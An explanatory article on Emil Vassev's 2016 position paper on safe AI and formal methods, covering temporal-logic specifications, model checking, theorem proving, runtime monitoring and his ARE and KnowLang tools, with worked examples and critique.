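# Emil Vassev's "Safe Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods" (2016)

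## The paper, its author and the methods it recommends

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and checking that it does. Engineers use them mainly where a software fault could kill people or cause the loss of a spacecraft. In October 2016 Emil Vassev, a software engineer at the University of Limerick in Ireland, published a short paper proposing that these methods could make artificial intelligence safer.

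*Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)* (2016) appears on pages 704 to 713 of volume 9952 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. The volume is the first part of the proceedings of ISoLA, a symposium on the practical use of formal methods, held in Corfu from 10 to 14 October 2016. Vassev is the only author, and Science Foundation Ireland funded the work. The paper was peer reviewed. As a position paper, it sets out a view and does not report an experiment.

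Vassev begins the abstract with AI that people already use, such as search engines, which retrieve information and keep learning to respond faster and more usefully. He writes that human inventors shaped this AI, but that it is growing more powerful every day and will "go beyond the original human intentions in the future". He therefore counts safety among the major questions raised by the spread of AI, and offers his view of how formal methods can "assist us in building safer and reliable AI". This is a more modest claim than the title suggests. Statements about the 2016 paper here are based on its abstract, while the details of Vassev's views come from a 2014 interview and a 2017 position paper he wrote with his Limerick colleague Mike Hinchey.

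Vassev and Hinchey's *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (2017) gives some idea of what going beyond human intentions might mean. They imagine an AI system whose programmers let it improve its own ability to identify hazards. Its criteria for a hazard could shift until it stops detecting dangers they built it to detect. Vassev and Hinchey connect this case with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

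### Vassev's background and the setting of the paper

Vassev came to AI safety from spacecraft software. He received his doctorate in computer science from Concordia University in Montreal in 2008, according to the biography in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. By January 2014 he was a research fellow at Lero, the Irish national software research centre, and he still listed Lero as his affiliation in 2017. He held a patent from work with NASA, and he led Lero's joint project with the European Space Agency on developing autonomous software and Lero's part in the European Union project ASCENS.

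ASCENS dealt with large groups of self-adaptive components. A self-adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. A space probe is the obvious example, since its operators are often too far away to step in when something breaks. Vassev's own tools, the requirements method ARE and the specification language KnowLang, were developed for such systems.

The 2016 paper belonged to an ISoLA track with the same concerns, "Rigorous Engineering of Collective Adaptive Systems". The contents list on the bibliographic website researchr (2016) places it between that track's introduction, on page 535, and the next track's introduction, on page 723. De Nicola, Jähnichen and Wirsing (2020), in *Rigorous engineering of collective adaptive systems*, counted 12 scientific contributions to the 2016 track, which matches the list if Vassev's paper is included and the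 two introductions are left out. The organisers' description of the track in ISoLA's *Tracks* (2016) covers robot swarms, smart cities and other systems whose parts have their own objectives and whose interactions may produce "unexpected phenomena". The symposium had a separate track for machine learning in software products.

Di Marzo Serugendo (2016) shared Vassev's unease about adaptive systems. Her paper, *Engineering Adaptivity, Universal Autonomous Systems Ethics and Compliance Issues*, was printed directly after his and grew out of a panel on whether engineers master their autonomous systems. She wrote that researchers still had no definite way to verify the emergent properties of collective adaptive systems, and asked whether it would be a good thing to build an adaptive system intelligent enough to take over.

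### Specifying a requirement: safety and liveness

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact, mathematical meaning. Take a pedestrian crossing with a light for cars, a light for pedestrians and a button. The ordinary requirement might be that nobody gets run over and nobody waits for ever. To make it formal, an engineer first picks out facts that are either true or false at any moment:

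- *c*: the cars have a green light
- *p*: the pedestrians have a green light
- *r*: the controller has registered a press of the button and has not yet answered it

The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things change over time:

- Safety property: **G** ¬(*c* ∧ *p*)
- Liveness property: **G** (*r* → **F** *p*)

Here **G** means "at every moment from now on", **F** means "now or at some later moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". So **G** ¬(*c* ∧ *p*) means "cars and pedestrians never have green at the same time", and **G** (*r* → **F** *p*) means "whenever a request is unanswered, the pedestrians eventually get green".

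A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Vassev defined them to MIRI in nearly the same words. He explained that to formalise a safety property, one describes the system's undesirable states and then describes behaviour that never leads to them. At the crossing, the undesirable state is the one in which *c* and *p* are both true.

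A controller needs both kinds of property, because one that always shows red to everybody satisfies the safety formula but is useless. One instant with both lights green refutes the safety property, but no finite period of watching can refute the liveness property, because the light may still change however long the pedestrian has waited. Engineers often solve this problem by adding a deadline. "Green within 60 seconds of the request" is a safety property, since a request still unanswered after 60 seconds is a bad event that somebody can observe.

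### What each method can and cannot show

Formal verification means proving that a model or program satisfies its formal specification. Vassev described two main ways of doing it, model checking and theorem proving.

Model checking is automatic verification that examines the states a system model can reach. Suppose the crossing's controller moves through five states: cars on green with no request, cars on green with a request waiting, all lights red, pedestrians on green, and all lights red again before the cars get their turn. After a request, the controller waits for a gap in the traffic before it stops the cars. A model checker examines all five states and confirms the safety property, because *c* and *p* are never both true. It then searches for a loop in which a request stays unanswered and finds one, in which the road is so busy that the gap never comes and the controller stays in the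 waiting state forever. The tool returns this sequence as a counterexample, and the engineer adds a maximum waiting time. The engineer did not have to suspect the problem beforehand, but the model had to allow for traffic without gaps.

For a model of this size, the result is as good as a proof. But Vassev told MIRI that the main problem of model checking is state explosion, in which the number of states rises exponentially with the number of processes running at once. Ten independent five-state controllers have about 9.8 million joint states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. He considers abstraction, which merges many fine-grained steps into a few coarse ones, the most efficient remedy, but he added that a model can become too coarse to represent the system adequately. Model checking also covers only the behaviour that somebody put into the model, which is why Vassev and Hinchey wrote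 that "unforeseen behavior cannot be model-checked".

Theorem proving derives the property from axioms by logical steps, usually with a program such as Isabelle checking each one. For the crossing, the proof could use induction. At the start only the car light is green, so the property holds. The controller's rules let each light turn green only while the other is red, so no single step can break the property. It therefore holds after any number of steps. Because this argument doesn't depend on counting states, deductive proof can handle systems with infinitely many. However, it is harder to automate. First-order logic, the standard logic for such proofs, is only semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists but may run forever if none does. In practice, people have often had to supply the key ideas, such as the right property to carry through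 the induction.

Testing runs the actual system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the engineers wanted. A failed test reveals a fault, but a passed test shows only that the system behaved well on that occasion. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery), Fulton and Platzer judge that establishing the safety of self-driving cars and drones through testing alone is intractable, and that formal verification makes the task easier by ruling out whole classes of bad behaviour at design time. Testing still has an advantage over proofs about a model, because it exercises the real lamps, wiring and compiled code. Vassev wanted to use testing and formal methods together, with tools generating test cases from formal specifications.

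Statistical model checking lies between the two. Its users simulate many runs of a model and estimate, to a chosen level of confidence, the probability that the property holds. For example, if 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That figure applies to real streets only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

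Runtime verification checks a system's actual behaviour against a specification while it runs. At the crossing, a small separate monitor would watch the two lights and raise an alarm if both were green. ISoLA's organisers paired it with runtime enforcement, in which the monitor also intervenes, perhaps by forcing every light to red. Monitoring does not require a complete model of the system, so it can catch behaviour that nobody foresaw. However, it covers only the current run up to the present moment, and an alarm without enforcement may come too late. A monitor also cannot report that a liveness property has failed unless the engineers have given that property a deadline.

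All of these methods check a system against its specification, which may itself be wrong. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Sanjit Seshia posted less than four months before Vassev's paper appeared, defines verified AI as AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness "with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". A model checker would pass a crossing that gives pedestrians half a second of green, because it satisfies both of the formulas above, even though a person with a walking stick could not cross in that time.

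Ten years after Vassev's paper, formal methods are still difficult to scale and use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of researchers and practitioners, concludes that formal methods provide rigour but "must be made scalable and usable in realistic engineering processes". The report places them alongside runtime verification, simulation and physical experiments.

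### Knowledge that engineers write and behaviour that systems learn

How much these methods can do for AI depends on the kind of AI. Vassev told MIRI that AI depends on people's ability to transfer knowledge to software, and that the represented knowledge can count as a formal specification of the system's "brain". In this view, engineers write down the facts, rules and goals, and another engineer can read a rule, judge whether it is right, and run it through a model checker with the rest of the design.

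In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the many numbers in a neural network, example by example, until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network follows, and there may be no short rule to write. Vassev and Hinchey give an everyday example of how this goes wrong. A user reads certain emails and then deletes them to keep the mailbox tidy, and the spam filter, which learns from deletions, starts to block messages that the user wanted. The filter learned what the data supported, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

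Vassev did consider learning. He told MIRI that a system needs an open-world model to learn, one that treats missing facts as unknown instead of false. But such a model is still a way of organising represented knowledge. The search engine in his 2016 abstract, his leading example of AI going beyond its makers' intentions, learns how to respond, so it fits rather awkwardly with an account of AI as knowledge that engineers have written down.

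Formal methods can still be useful when a system learns. A trained network is a mathematical function, so one can try to prove things about it, for instance that slightly brightening an image never changes the output. The 2024 article *Formal Methods for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this requires different tools for perception, its main example of a learned subsystem. Another approach leaves the network as it is and puts a verified guard around it. Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, describes this as shielding, a kind of runtime enforcement for systems that use deep learning.

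If the crossing's button were replaced with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise waiting pedestrians, *r* would become true when the network detected someone. The proof of **G** (*r* → **F** *p*) would still hold, and a shield could still prevent both lights from being green at once, whatever the network's output. But if the network failed to recognise a man in a dark coat, *r* would stay false and he would keep waiting, even though the controller fully satisfied its specification. To prevent this, someone would have to define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a person.

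## Vassev's argument and its weak points

Vassev's answers to MIRI in January 2014 amount to an argument with four premises, though he never numbered them:

1. AI rests on represented knowledge, and engineers can specify that knowledge formally.
2. Engineers can state what safety demands of a system as requirements.
3. They can check the system against those requirements.
4. This checking adds to what testing achieves and does not replace it.

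The conclusion is that formal methods can help make AI safer, the same modest claim as in the 2016 abstract. The conclusion would still be true if the premises held only for some AI systems, so most objections to the premises narrow the argument's scope without refuting it.

### AI as written knowledge

Vassev described machine intelligence as a sequence of steps in which sensors supply data and software interprets the data in context, then draws conclusions. A car's software might go from a pressure reading to "the front left tyre is flat", and from there to "stop before the crosswalk". Engineers can write down the rule behind each step and apply formal methods to those rules.

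Vassev added that AI is limited by the functions of the system it controls. A car without a pressure sensor may miss a slow puncture however good its rules are. When his interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked about two research cultures, one that adds safety near the end of development and one that designs for it from the start, Vassev leaned towards the second.

A car driven by a neural network may contain no such rules. In *Trustworthy "blackbox" Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak, who work in Vassev's field, describe a shift towards foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and reuse for many purposes. They call these models "self-supervised blackboxes". A developer of software-testing tools called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation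 FAR.AI. That is too strong if it means nobody can prove anything about a system containing a network, since a verified shield can restrict what the network's outputs do. But Vassev's premise requires a knowledge base that engineers can read and correct, and a shield doesn't give them one.

The physicist Max Tegmark suggested a way around this in another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He conjectured that as a network becomes more intelligent, more of its knowledge can be extracted as a share of the whole, until a very capable system could export what it knows as provably safe code. Engineers could then verify that code and run it in place of the network. If Tegmark is right, Vassev's premise might eventually hold for learned systems too. Perception looks like the hardest part to export, since people recognise children easily but cannot write down the rule they use.

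### From hazards to requirements

Vassev gave MIRI a four-stage process for deriving safety requirements, and separately discussed a self-driving car that slows down near a school. Applied to that car, the process might go like this:

1. **Hazard identification.** Engineers list the conditions that may lead to an accident. One is the car passing a school at 30 mph as lessons end.
2. **Hazard analysis.** They trace how the car could get from a safe state to the accident. A child steps out 15 metres ahead. With firm braking and a third of a second's delay, the car needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 mph, but only about 9 metres from 20 mph.
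3. **Identifying safety capabilities.** They work out what the car must be able to do, which here means detecting the school, measuring its own speed and braking in time.
4. **Requirements derivation.** They write requirements that prevent the hazard or make the accident less serious. Vassev's requirement was that the car slow to 20 mph when it gets close to children or a school.

He proposed similar rules for other situations. In snow, ice or poor visibility, the car should keep its speed low and turn on its lights and wipers. If the brakes malfunction near pedestrians, it should turn off its engine. Vassev called these behaviours self-* objectives, which are supporting goals that a system pursues when something threatens its original goal.

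Writing the school rule formally already improves it. Let *n* mean that the car is within 100 metres of a school, and let *v* be its speed in miles per hour. The rule is **G** (*n* → *v* ≤ 20), or "whenever the car is near a school, its speed is at most 20". A car that arrives at 30 mph breaks this rule on crossing the 100-metre line. Gentle braking from 30 to 20 mph takes about 25 metres, so the car has to start slowing at least 125 metres from the school. An engineer with only the English sentence could easily overlook the need to brake before the line.

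Muehlhauser had asked which requirements would make people more confident that the car would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev replied that engineers should determine "all the critical situations" involving the car close to pedestrians, and specify a behaviour for each. This approach depends heavily on the list being complete. Suppose the engineers forget about school buses that stop on country roads, and the car passes one at 50 mph, miles from any school, while children are getting off. The car still satisfies the formula because *n* is false, and a correct proof of the school rule would not reveal the omission.

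In 2017, Vassev and Hinchey asked whether engineers could cover the whole set of behaviours, and wrote that the number of situations "might be close to infinity". They suggested restricting a system to a context that engineers can survey, such as a smart train or a home with a few sensors, and specifying classes of behaviour where engineers cannot list every case. Lero is less cautious in its account of the car study, where it refers to "modeling and testing all the critical situations" near pedestrians. That might be possible for a train on a closed track, but on public roads nobody could tell whether the list of situations was complete.

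A safety rule can also create a hazard. In a car whose power steering depends on the engine, turning off the engine when the brakes fail makes it harder to steer around the pedestrian. Engineers would have to put each new rule through the same four stages.

Sensor errors also weaken the guarantee, as they did with the camera at the pedestrian crossing, because the proof covers only the value of *n* in the car's software. If 10,000 cars each pass a school twice a day on 190 school days a year, they make 3.8 million passes. If they recognise the school 99.9 per cent of the time, they fail to slow down on about 3,800 of those passes, even though the software never violates its formula. If measurements show that the position error never exceeds 10 metres, engineers can widen the zone by 10 metres and prove the rule for the car's true position, but a wider zone does not help when a new school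 is missing from the map.

Finally, an adaptive system might change its own hazard criteria after the engineers have finished the proof. To prevent this, Vassev and Hinchey set a range of adaptation. Safety properties must always hold, and the system may not adapt in ways that weaken them unless a human changes the range. For instance, the car could learn to brake more smoothly, but it could not alter the 20 mph limit or the definition of *n*. This seems sound, though it protects only the properties that engineers thought to include.

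### Checking the requirements

The main obstacle to model checking the car is state explosion. If each component has four states (working, degraded, failed and restarting), ten components have 1,048,576 combinations, which a program could check in about a second at a million per second. At the same rate, the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations of twenty components would take about 13 days, and those of thirty components would take more than 36,000 years. Borda, Pasquale and colleagues warn in *Compositional Verification of Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* that the large state space of such systems can make formal verification intractable.

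Vassev's preferred remedy was abstraction. If the car records its speed in tenths of a mile per hour from 0 to 99.9, the speed has 1,000 possible values. The school rule needs only two, "at most 20" and "above 20". As long as the simplified model keeps every behaviour of the detailed one, a proof that the rule always holds in the simplified model also applies to the detailed one. But "above 20" is too coarse to show whether the car can stop within 15 metres, since it can from 25 mph but not from 30. Vassev also called for better symbolic model checking, which handles a large set of states as a single formula instead of visiting them one by one.

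#### Deductive guarantees

A deductive guarantee is a complete proof that a property holds. Vassev told MIRI that engineers can obtain one only for simple safety properties, because the search for a complete proof often never ends. He said they might fail to prove even the school rule, since the desired conclusion may follow from some premises while others lead to a refutation.

His explanation is wrong for classical logic, where a conclusion that follows from some of the rules still follows when more are added. The danger is that the rules contradict each other, for example if one limits the car to 20 mph and another requires at least 25 mph on the same road. Every conclusion then follows, so the proof is worthless. Engineers need to look for such contradictions, which are faults in the requirements rather than limits on what people can prove.

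Vassev also concluded too much from undecidability. No program can settle every formula of first-order logic, but a proof about one system may still be possible. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, verified a controller that keeps an aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates close to those of a reference model in adverse conditions. He wrote down the general form of the assumptions and guarantees, leaving some values open. This reduced verification to the problem of whether some choice of those values works for all states of the system, which a program called QEPCAD solved. Vassev himself recommended work on decidable logics, for which a program can always reach an answer.

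Vassev named limited automation as another obstacle to deductive proof. In his talk, Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes the formal specification and an AI system produces verified software. The better this works, the more the result depends on the person's specification, and therefore on the hazard list.

#### Probabilistic guarantees

A probabilistic guarantee gives the probability that a property holds. Vassev considered such guarantees weaker than deductive ones, but useful for complex properties that engineers could not otherwise handle. He suggested using both kinds for different properties of the same system.

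Suppose the car's camera misses one school in 100 and its map misses one in 50. If the two errors are independent, both fail at one school in 5,000. A model checker can derive that figure exactly from a model that assumes independence, but the assumption may be false. For example, a newly opened school may have no road signs yet and also be missing from the map. In the worst case, every school that the camera misses is also missing from the map, and the true figure is one in 100, fifty times higher. Attackers increase the danger because they can choose the circumstances in which a system fails. Vassev and Hinchey considered the risk of a successful attack extremely high if the attackers know the parameters of the system's adaptive behaviour.

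Engineers can update the probabilities while a system is running. In his doctoral thesis, *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2016), Gerasimou studied systems that use observations made during operation to repeat the verification and adjust their behaviour. He finished the thesis a month before Vassev presented his paper.

#### Liveness properties

Vassev was inconsistent about liveness. He told MIRI that verification techniques check both safety and liveness properties, but soon afterwards gave liveness as an example of uncertainty that is hard to formalise. He and Hinchey repeated the second claim in 2017. But temporal logic expresses liveness properties easily. The formula for the pedestrian crossing, for example, has an exact meaning even though it leaves the waiting time unspecified.

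Vassev's argument was stronger for what he called soft goals, which a system can satisfy to varying degrees. "Drive considerately" is one example. Engineers can replace it with measurable limits on braking, noise and distance from cyclists, but a car could meet all of these and still drive inconsiderately.

### Combining methods for adaptive systems

Since each method has its limits, Vassev pointed MIRI to an approach that combines several. He co-wrote *Verification of adaptive systems* (Pullum, Cui and colleagues, 2012), which argued that current methods could not give a high level of assurance for adaptive systems, and called its combination of methods "a complete approach". *The AdaptiV approach to verification of adaptive systems* (Rouff, Buskens and colleagues, 2012) presented the same combination in an almost identical abstract, and had the same authors except for Vassev.

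A later paper gives more detail. Vassev and Hinchey, in *Stability Analysis for Adaptive Behavior*, a position paper from 2018, divide the work into five parts:

1. Stability analysis separates the stable components of a model from the unstable ones.
2. State-space reduction shrinks the unstable components without losing critical detail.
3. Simulations on high-performance computers explore what remains and provide statistical evidence.
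4. Compositional verification combines the results for the individual components.
5. Operational monitors detect and correct unstable behaviour while the system runs.

Model checking deals with the stable components. To find them, engineers linearise the system, replacing its equations with simpler ones that are accurate near an operating point. For a car holding 20 mph, the simplified equation might be d*v*/d*t* = −0.5(*v* − 20), with time in seconds. If a gust of wind pushes the speed up to 24 mph, the excess of 4 mph shrinks to about half a mile per hour within four seconds, so the behaviour is stable. With several variables, engineers examine the eigenvalues of a matrix to see whether small disturbances grow or die away. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the system returns to its operating point.

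This result covers only small disturbances, and on ice the simplified equation may no longer apply. Stability is also different from safety, since a car can hold a stable 40 mph past a school. Vassev and Hinchey treat stable behaviour as deterministic and unstable behaviour as non-deterministic, and consider stable behaviour suitable for model checking because it is deterministic. But a pencil balanced on its point is unstable even though its fall follows deterministic laws, and model checkers routinely handle non-deterministic systems by examining every possible choice.

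Compositional verification probably reduces the checking work the most. Suppose one team proves that the car's locator announces every school at least 125 metres ahead, and another proves that the speed controller reaches 20 mph within 25 metres of an announcement. Together these results imply the school rule, and neither team has to model the other's component in full. In the ideal case, twenty components with four states each require 80 local checks instead of 1.1 trillion. This reduction disappears if the components affect each other in ways the teams left out, such as through a shared power supply whose failure disables both.

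In 2018 Vassev and Hinchey still had to work out how to trace a system's path between two states and how far it could stray before it counted as unstable. They also had yet to develop the techniques for state reduction. The first two parts were unfinished six years after the 2012 papers had called the approach complete. Work on monitors has progressed further, including by other researchers. Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports real flight tests in which formally specified monitors safeguarded drone operations and machine-learning components.

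### Adding to testing, and the 99 per cent figure

Vassev's last premise is the easiest to defend. He argued that even if testing could find every flaw that verification finds, formal methods would still improve the requirements and help engineers choose better tests. They also reveal some flaws before anyone has built the system. For the school rule, a tool could generate tests just inside and just outside the 100-metre line, at speeds slightly above and below 20 mph, where mistakes are most likely.

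Vassev's own work also shows why testing remains necessary. In *Modeling Self-adaptation* (2018), he simulated a car with a flat tyre approaching a crosswalk. The designers' preferred response, with an initial weight of 0.5, was to prevent speeding, steer right and then stop. After simulations that included rain, snow and ice, the software favoured steering right, stopping and then preventing speeding, a sequence that had started with the lowest weight, 0.2. The researchers supplied both the conditions and the feedback, so the experiment shows that the software can revise its designers' preferences, but not that the new sequence is safest on a real road. Such revision also makes verification harder, because a proof about the designers' first choice would not cover the sequence the software later preferred. Engineers would have to verify every sequence it might select.

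Muehlhauser asked how much extra confidence formal methods provide, giving the example of a space probe with a 70 per cent chance of success after testing alone and 90 per cent after testing and verification. Vassev's intuition was that, depending on the system's complexity, formal methods might help engineers build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". He offered no measurement to support this and gave no figure for testing alone, so we can't tell from his answer how much formal methods add.

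Vassev also did not specify what the 99 per cent refers to. For a probe on a single mission, a 99 per cent chance of success would be excellent. For a car, 99 per cent per journey would mean one unsafe journey in a hundred, or about one every seven weeks at two journeys a day. Engineers of hazardous systems may need a failure rate closer to one in a million uses. When Vassev and Hinchey reused the passage in 2017, they dropped the number and wrote only of "considerably higher safe autonomy".

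Vassev told MIRI that 100 per cent safety is impossible, especially for a car in an open and unpredictable environment, and in 2018 he cited his 2016 paper for the same point. He also said that engineers cannot yet formalise human principles related to ethics, feelings and cultural differences. Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues agree that ethical decisions still need human intelligence.

This last admission matters for the worry in the 2016 abstract that AI will go beyond human intentions. Engineers can formalise a 20 mph limit near a school, but the intention behind it is for the car to take care around children. A car that drove at 20 mph towards a crowd of pupils stepping off the pavement would defeat that purpose while still obeying the limit.

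## How ARE and KnowLang turn goals into specifications

Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE) is a method for working out what a self-adaptive system should do when something threatens its goals. KnowLang is a formal language for recording the results so that the system can use them while it runs. Neither tool is named in the abstract of *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)*, but Vassev had been publishing on both for several years by 2016. The behaviours he proposed for the self-driving car, such as slowing down near a school, are self-* objectives of the kind that ARE produces.

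In *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang* (2015), Vassev applied both tools to Science Clouds, a platform on which universities and individual users pool their notebooks, desktops and servers. Machines that run an application together form an ensemble. The platform has to keep applications running even as machines join, leave or fail.

### From goals to self-* objectives

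ARE begins with goal-oriented requirements engineering, an established approach in which engineers ask what a system is for before they decide what functions it needs. They list current problems and state the opposite of each as a goal, so "applications stop when their machine fails" becomes "applications keep running when their machine fails". They then find more detailed goals by asking how the system could meet a goal, and more general ones by asking why anybody wants it. For each goal, they record its actors (the people and components involved) and its targets (the things it concerns).

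The result is a diagram called a goals model. The one for Science Clouds has four levels, with "provide resources" at the top and small preparatory tasks, such as starting the platform on a virtual machine, at the bottom. One of the main goals in between, Provide SCP, is to give developers and scientists a Science Cloud Platform (SCP) where they can build and run applications. At this stage, the goals are still written in ordinary language.

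Next, the engineers apply the generic autonomy requirements (GAR), a checklist of what autonomous systems tend to need whatever their purpose. They adapt the checklist to their field and then go through it for each goal. Its main item is the self-* objectives, where the star stands for words such as "healing", "optimizing" or "protecting". The other eight items are assistive requirements, which support those objectives:

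| Requirement | Meaning | Example from Science Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Data that the system needs for reasoning | Each machine's memory and storage capacity |
| Awareness | Working out the current state from knowledge and sensor data | Which machines belong to an ensemble |
| Monitoring | Collecting raw data | Processor load |
| Adaptability | Being able to change behaviour or structure | Adjusting how machines share the load |
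| Dynamicity | Being technically able to make changes while running | Forming a new ensemble |
| Robustness | Coping with errors | Surviving a failed data transfer |
| Resilience | Recovering from disruption | Repairing a lost connection |
| Mobility | What can move | Applications and data |

Robustness and resilience are soft goals, so Vassev wanted engineers to specify what degree of satisfaction is good enough, for example as a probability. His Science Clouds list includes robustness to machine failures but gives no figure, so someone would have to supply one before anyone could test whether the platform met that requirement.

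Some self-* objectives come from known problems in the field, and others from constraints on a goal. In Science Clouds, a service-level agreement may limit how much processor power an application can use. If the application exceeds the limit, the machine slows it down. An application may also need a particular delay between machines, so another objective can make machines that respond too quickly wait before sending.

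ARE covers only part of what a safe system needs. In *Modeling Swarm Robotics with KnowLang*, Vassev and Hinchey leave a system's regular functional and non-functional requirements to conventional methods. For a self-driving car, those methods would specify that the brakes must work, and ARE would deal with what the car does if they fail.

The engineers then record each objective together with a scenario for achieving it. Vassev calls this pair a requirements chunk. One threat to Provide SCP is that a machine runs out of processing capacity, and the chunk for it looks like this in shortened form:

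- **Objective:** Self-optimizing_1, under which an overloaded machine shifts part of its work to another member of its ensemble
- **Goal assisted:** Provide SCP
- **Actors:** the ensemble, its machines, their resources and the applications
- **Target:** sharing the running of applications
- **Scenario:** a machine detects consistently high processor load, or heavy use of disk space as a substitute for memory, and asks another machine to take over some applications

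Engineers can join chunks with AND if a goal needs all of them, or with OR if they are alternatives. They can also refine a chunk into more detailed ones.

### What a KnowLang specification contains

A KnowLang specification is a knowledge base with three tiers. The knowledge corpuses hold the system's knowledge, including an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things in its world and how they are related. The operators ASK and TELL retrieve and update this knowledge. The inference primitives are algorithms that derive new knowledge from existing knowledge. For example, when a machine's processor load rises, the platform can use TELL to record the reading. If it then uses ASK to find out whether the machine is overloaded, the inference algorithms combine the reading with the definition of "overloaded".

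Vassev, Hinchey and Gaudin (2012), in *Knowledge Representation for Self-Adaptive Behavior*, acknowledged that looking up facts and reasoning with them can slow a system significantly, and that ordinary program code would be faster. They argued that such code suits a fixed set of tasks, whereas AI has to handle tasks that nobody can list in advance. This argument is reasonable for a cloud platform but weaker for a car, which at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres in the half second that a slow lookup might take.

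The ontology consists of concepts, which resemble classes in programming. For example, "Application" is a concept, and a particular weather simulation is an object in it. Concepts have properties, functions and states, and a state is an expression that is either true or false at any moment. Metrics link the knowledge base to sensors by naming the sensors' readings. Relations connect two concepts or objects and may have probabilities. Relations with probabilities form a Bayesian network, a graph in which evidence about one thing changes how likely other things are.

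Policies connect this knowledge to behaviour. Vassev defines a policy as follows:

```
π := < g, Siπ, [Rπ], Nπ, Aπ, map(Nπ, Aπ, [Z]) >
```

The angle brackets enclose an ordered list of parts, and square brackets mark the optional ones:

- *g* is the policy's goal. It is a change to a desired state, written ⇒ *s*′, or a change from one particular state to another, written *s* ⇒ *s*′.
- *Siπ* is the set of situations that may trigger the policy. A situation combines a state with the actions that led to it, the actions possible from it and, optionally, earlier events.
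- *Rπ* is the set of relations between those situations and the policy, with probabilities if the engineers want them.
- *Nπ* is a set of further conditions, each either true or false.
- *Aπ* is the set of actions that the policy can use.
- *map* pairs conditions with actions, and *Z* gives the probabilities when several pairs compete.

When a situation triggers a policy, the system checks the policy's conditions, and those that hold determine the actions. Keeping situations and conditions separate lets one policy respond to the same threat in different ways. *Autonomy Requirements Engineering* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) gives an example in a partial specification for BepiColombo, the European Space Agency's mission to Mercury. High radiation triggers a self-protection policy. If the reading is below 90, the spacecraft shades its instruments and turns off electronics, and if it is 90 or more,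 the spacecraft moves away.

### The overloaded machine in KnowLang

The Science Clouds specification begins by defining overload. With the long path names removed, the definition is:

```
STATE OverloadedCPU { CPU_Usage.VALUE > 0.95 }
```

`STATE` defines the state `OverloadedCPU`, and the braces enclose the test for it. `CPU_Usage` is a metric, `VALUE` is its latest reading, and the state is true when that reading is above 95 per cent. The requirements chunk specified *consistently* high load, but this test uses a single reading, so a spike lasting a fraction of a second would satisfy it. Engineers could fix this by making the metric an average over the last minute.

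The self-* objective becomes a goal:

```
CONCEPT_GOAL Self-optimizing_1 {
  DEPART { OverloadedCPU }
  ARRIVE { ApplicationTransferred AND NOT OverloadedCPU }
}
```

`DEPART` gives the starting state, *s* in the definition above, and `ARRIVE` gives the desired state, *s*′. The machine has to start out overloaded and end up having transferred an application and no longer being overloaded. A policy then provides the behaviour:

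```
CONCEPT_POLICY ReduceCPUOverhead {
  POLICY_GOAL { Self-optimizing_1 }
  POLICY_SITUATIONS { HighCPUUsage }
  CONDITIONS { Executing }
  DO_ACTIONS { StartCommunication, TransferApplication,
               StopCommunication }
}
```

The first two lines inside the braces correspond to *g* and *Siπ*. The situation `HighCPUUsage` holds whenever `OverloadedCPU` is true. `CONDITIONS` corresponds to *Nπ* and requires the machine to be running an application. If it is, the machine opens a connection to another machine, transfers an application and closes the connection.

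The goal and the policy are inconsistent. Vassev defines `ApplicationTransferred` as true only when the transfer is the machine's *last* successful action. But the policy ends by closing the connection, which makes `ApplicationTransferred` false again. Read literally, the specification allows the machine to reach its goal only between the transfer and the closing of the connection, and only if its load has already dropped by then. A state that records any transfer since the overload began would solve the problem. A model checker could have found the mistake in a model with only a few states.

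### How the system chooses an action

While the system runs, a program called the KnowLang Reasoner repeatedly evaluates the states and determines which situations hold. Vassev linked `HighCPUUsage` to two policies. `ReduceCPUOverhead` has a probability of 0.5 and the fallback, `AIReduceCPUOverhead`, has 0.4, so the reasoner applies `ReduceCPUOverhead` first. If the transfer fails because the connection is broken, the reasoner shifts the probabilities towards the fallback.

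The fallback policy can slow the application down (0.5), stop it (0.4) or let the reasoner generate a sequence of actions (0.1). Slowing or stopping the application can relieve the processor, but it transfers nothing, so it can't achieve the goal as Vassev wrote it. If the reasoner measured success strictly by the goal, it would count a remedy that worked as a failure.

The two policy probabilities add up to 0.9, so they aren't a complete probability distribution. They are better read as the designer's initial preference, which is how Vassev describes them, and not as estimates of how often each policy works.

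Vassev and colleagues illustrated the learning with a robot that carries items from A to B. It starts with a preference of 0.9 for the shorter route and 0.1 for the longer one. After the robot finds the shorter route blocked and succeeds with the longer one, the preferences become 0.8 and 0.2. If the blockage continues, they eventually reach 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot starts taking the longer route first. The paper gives no formula for calculating these numbers.

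This kind of learning depends on the system surviving its failures. The robot can take a detour when its route is blocked, but a car whose brakes have failed near a crosswalk may get only one attempt. The designer's initial preferences therefore matter most in emergencies, when the system has the fewest chances to correct them.

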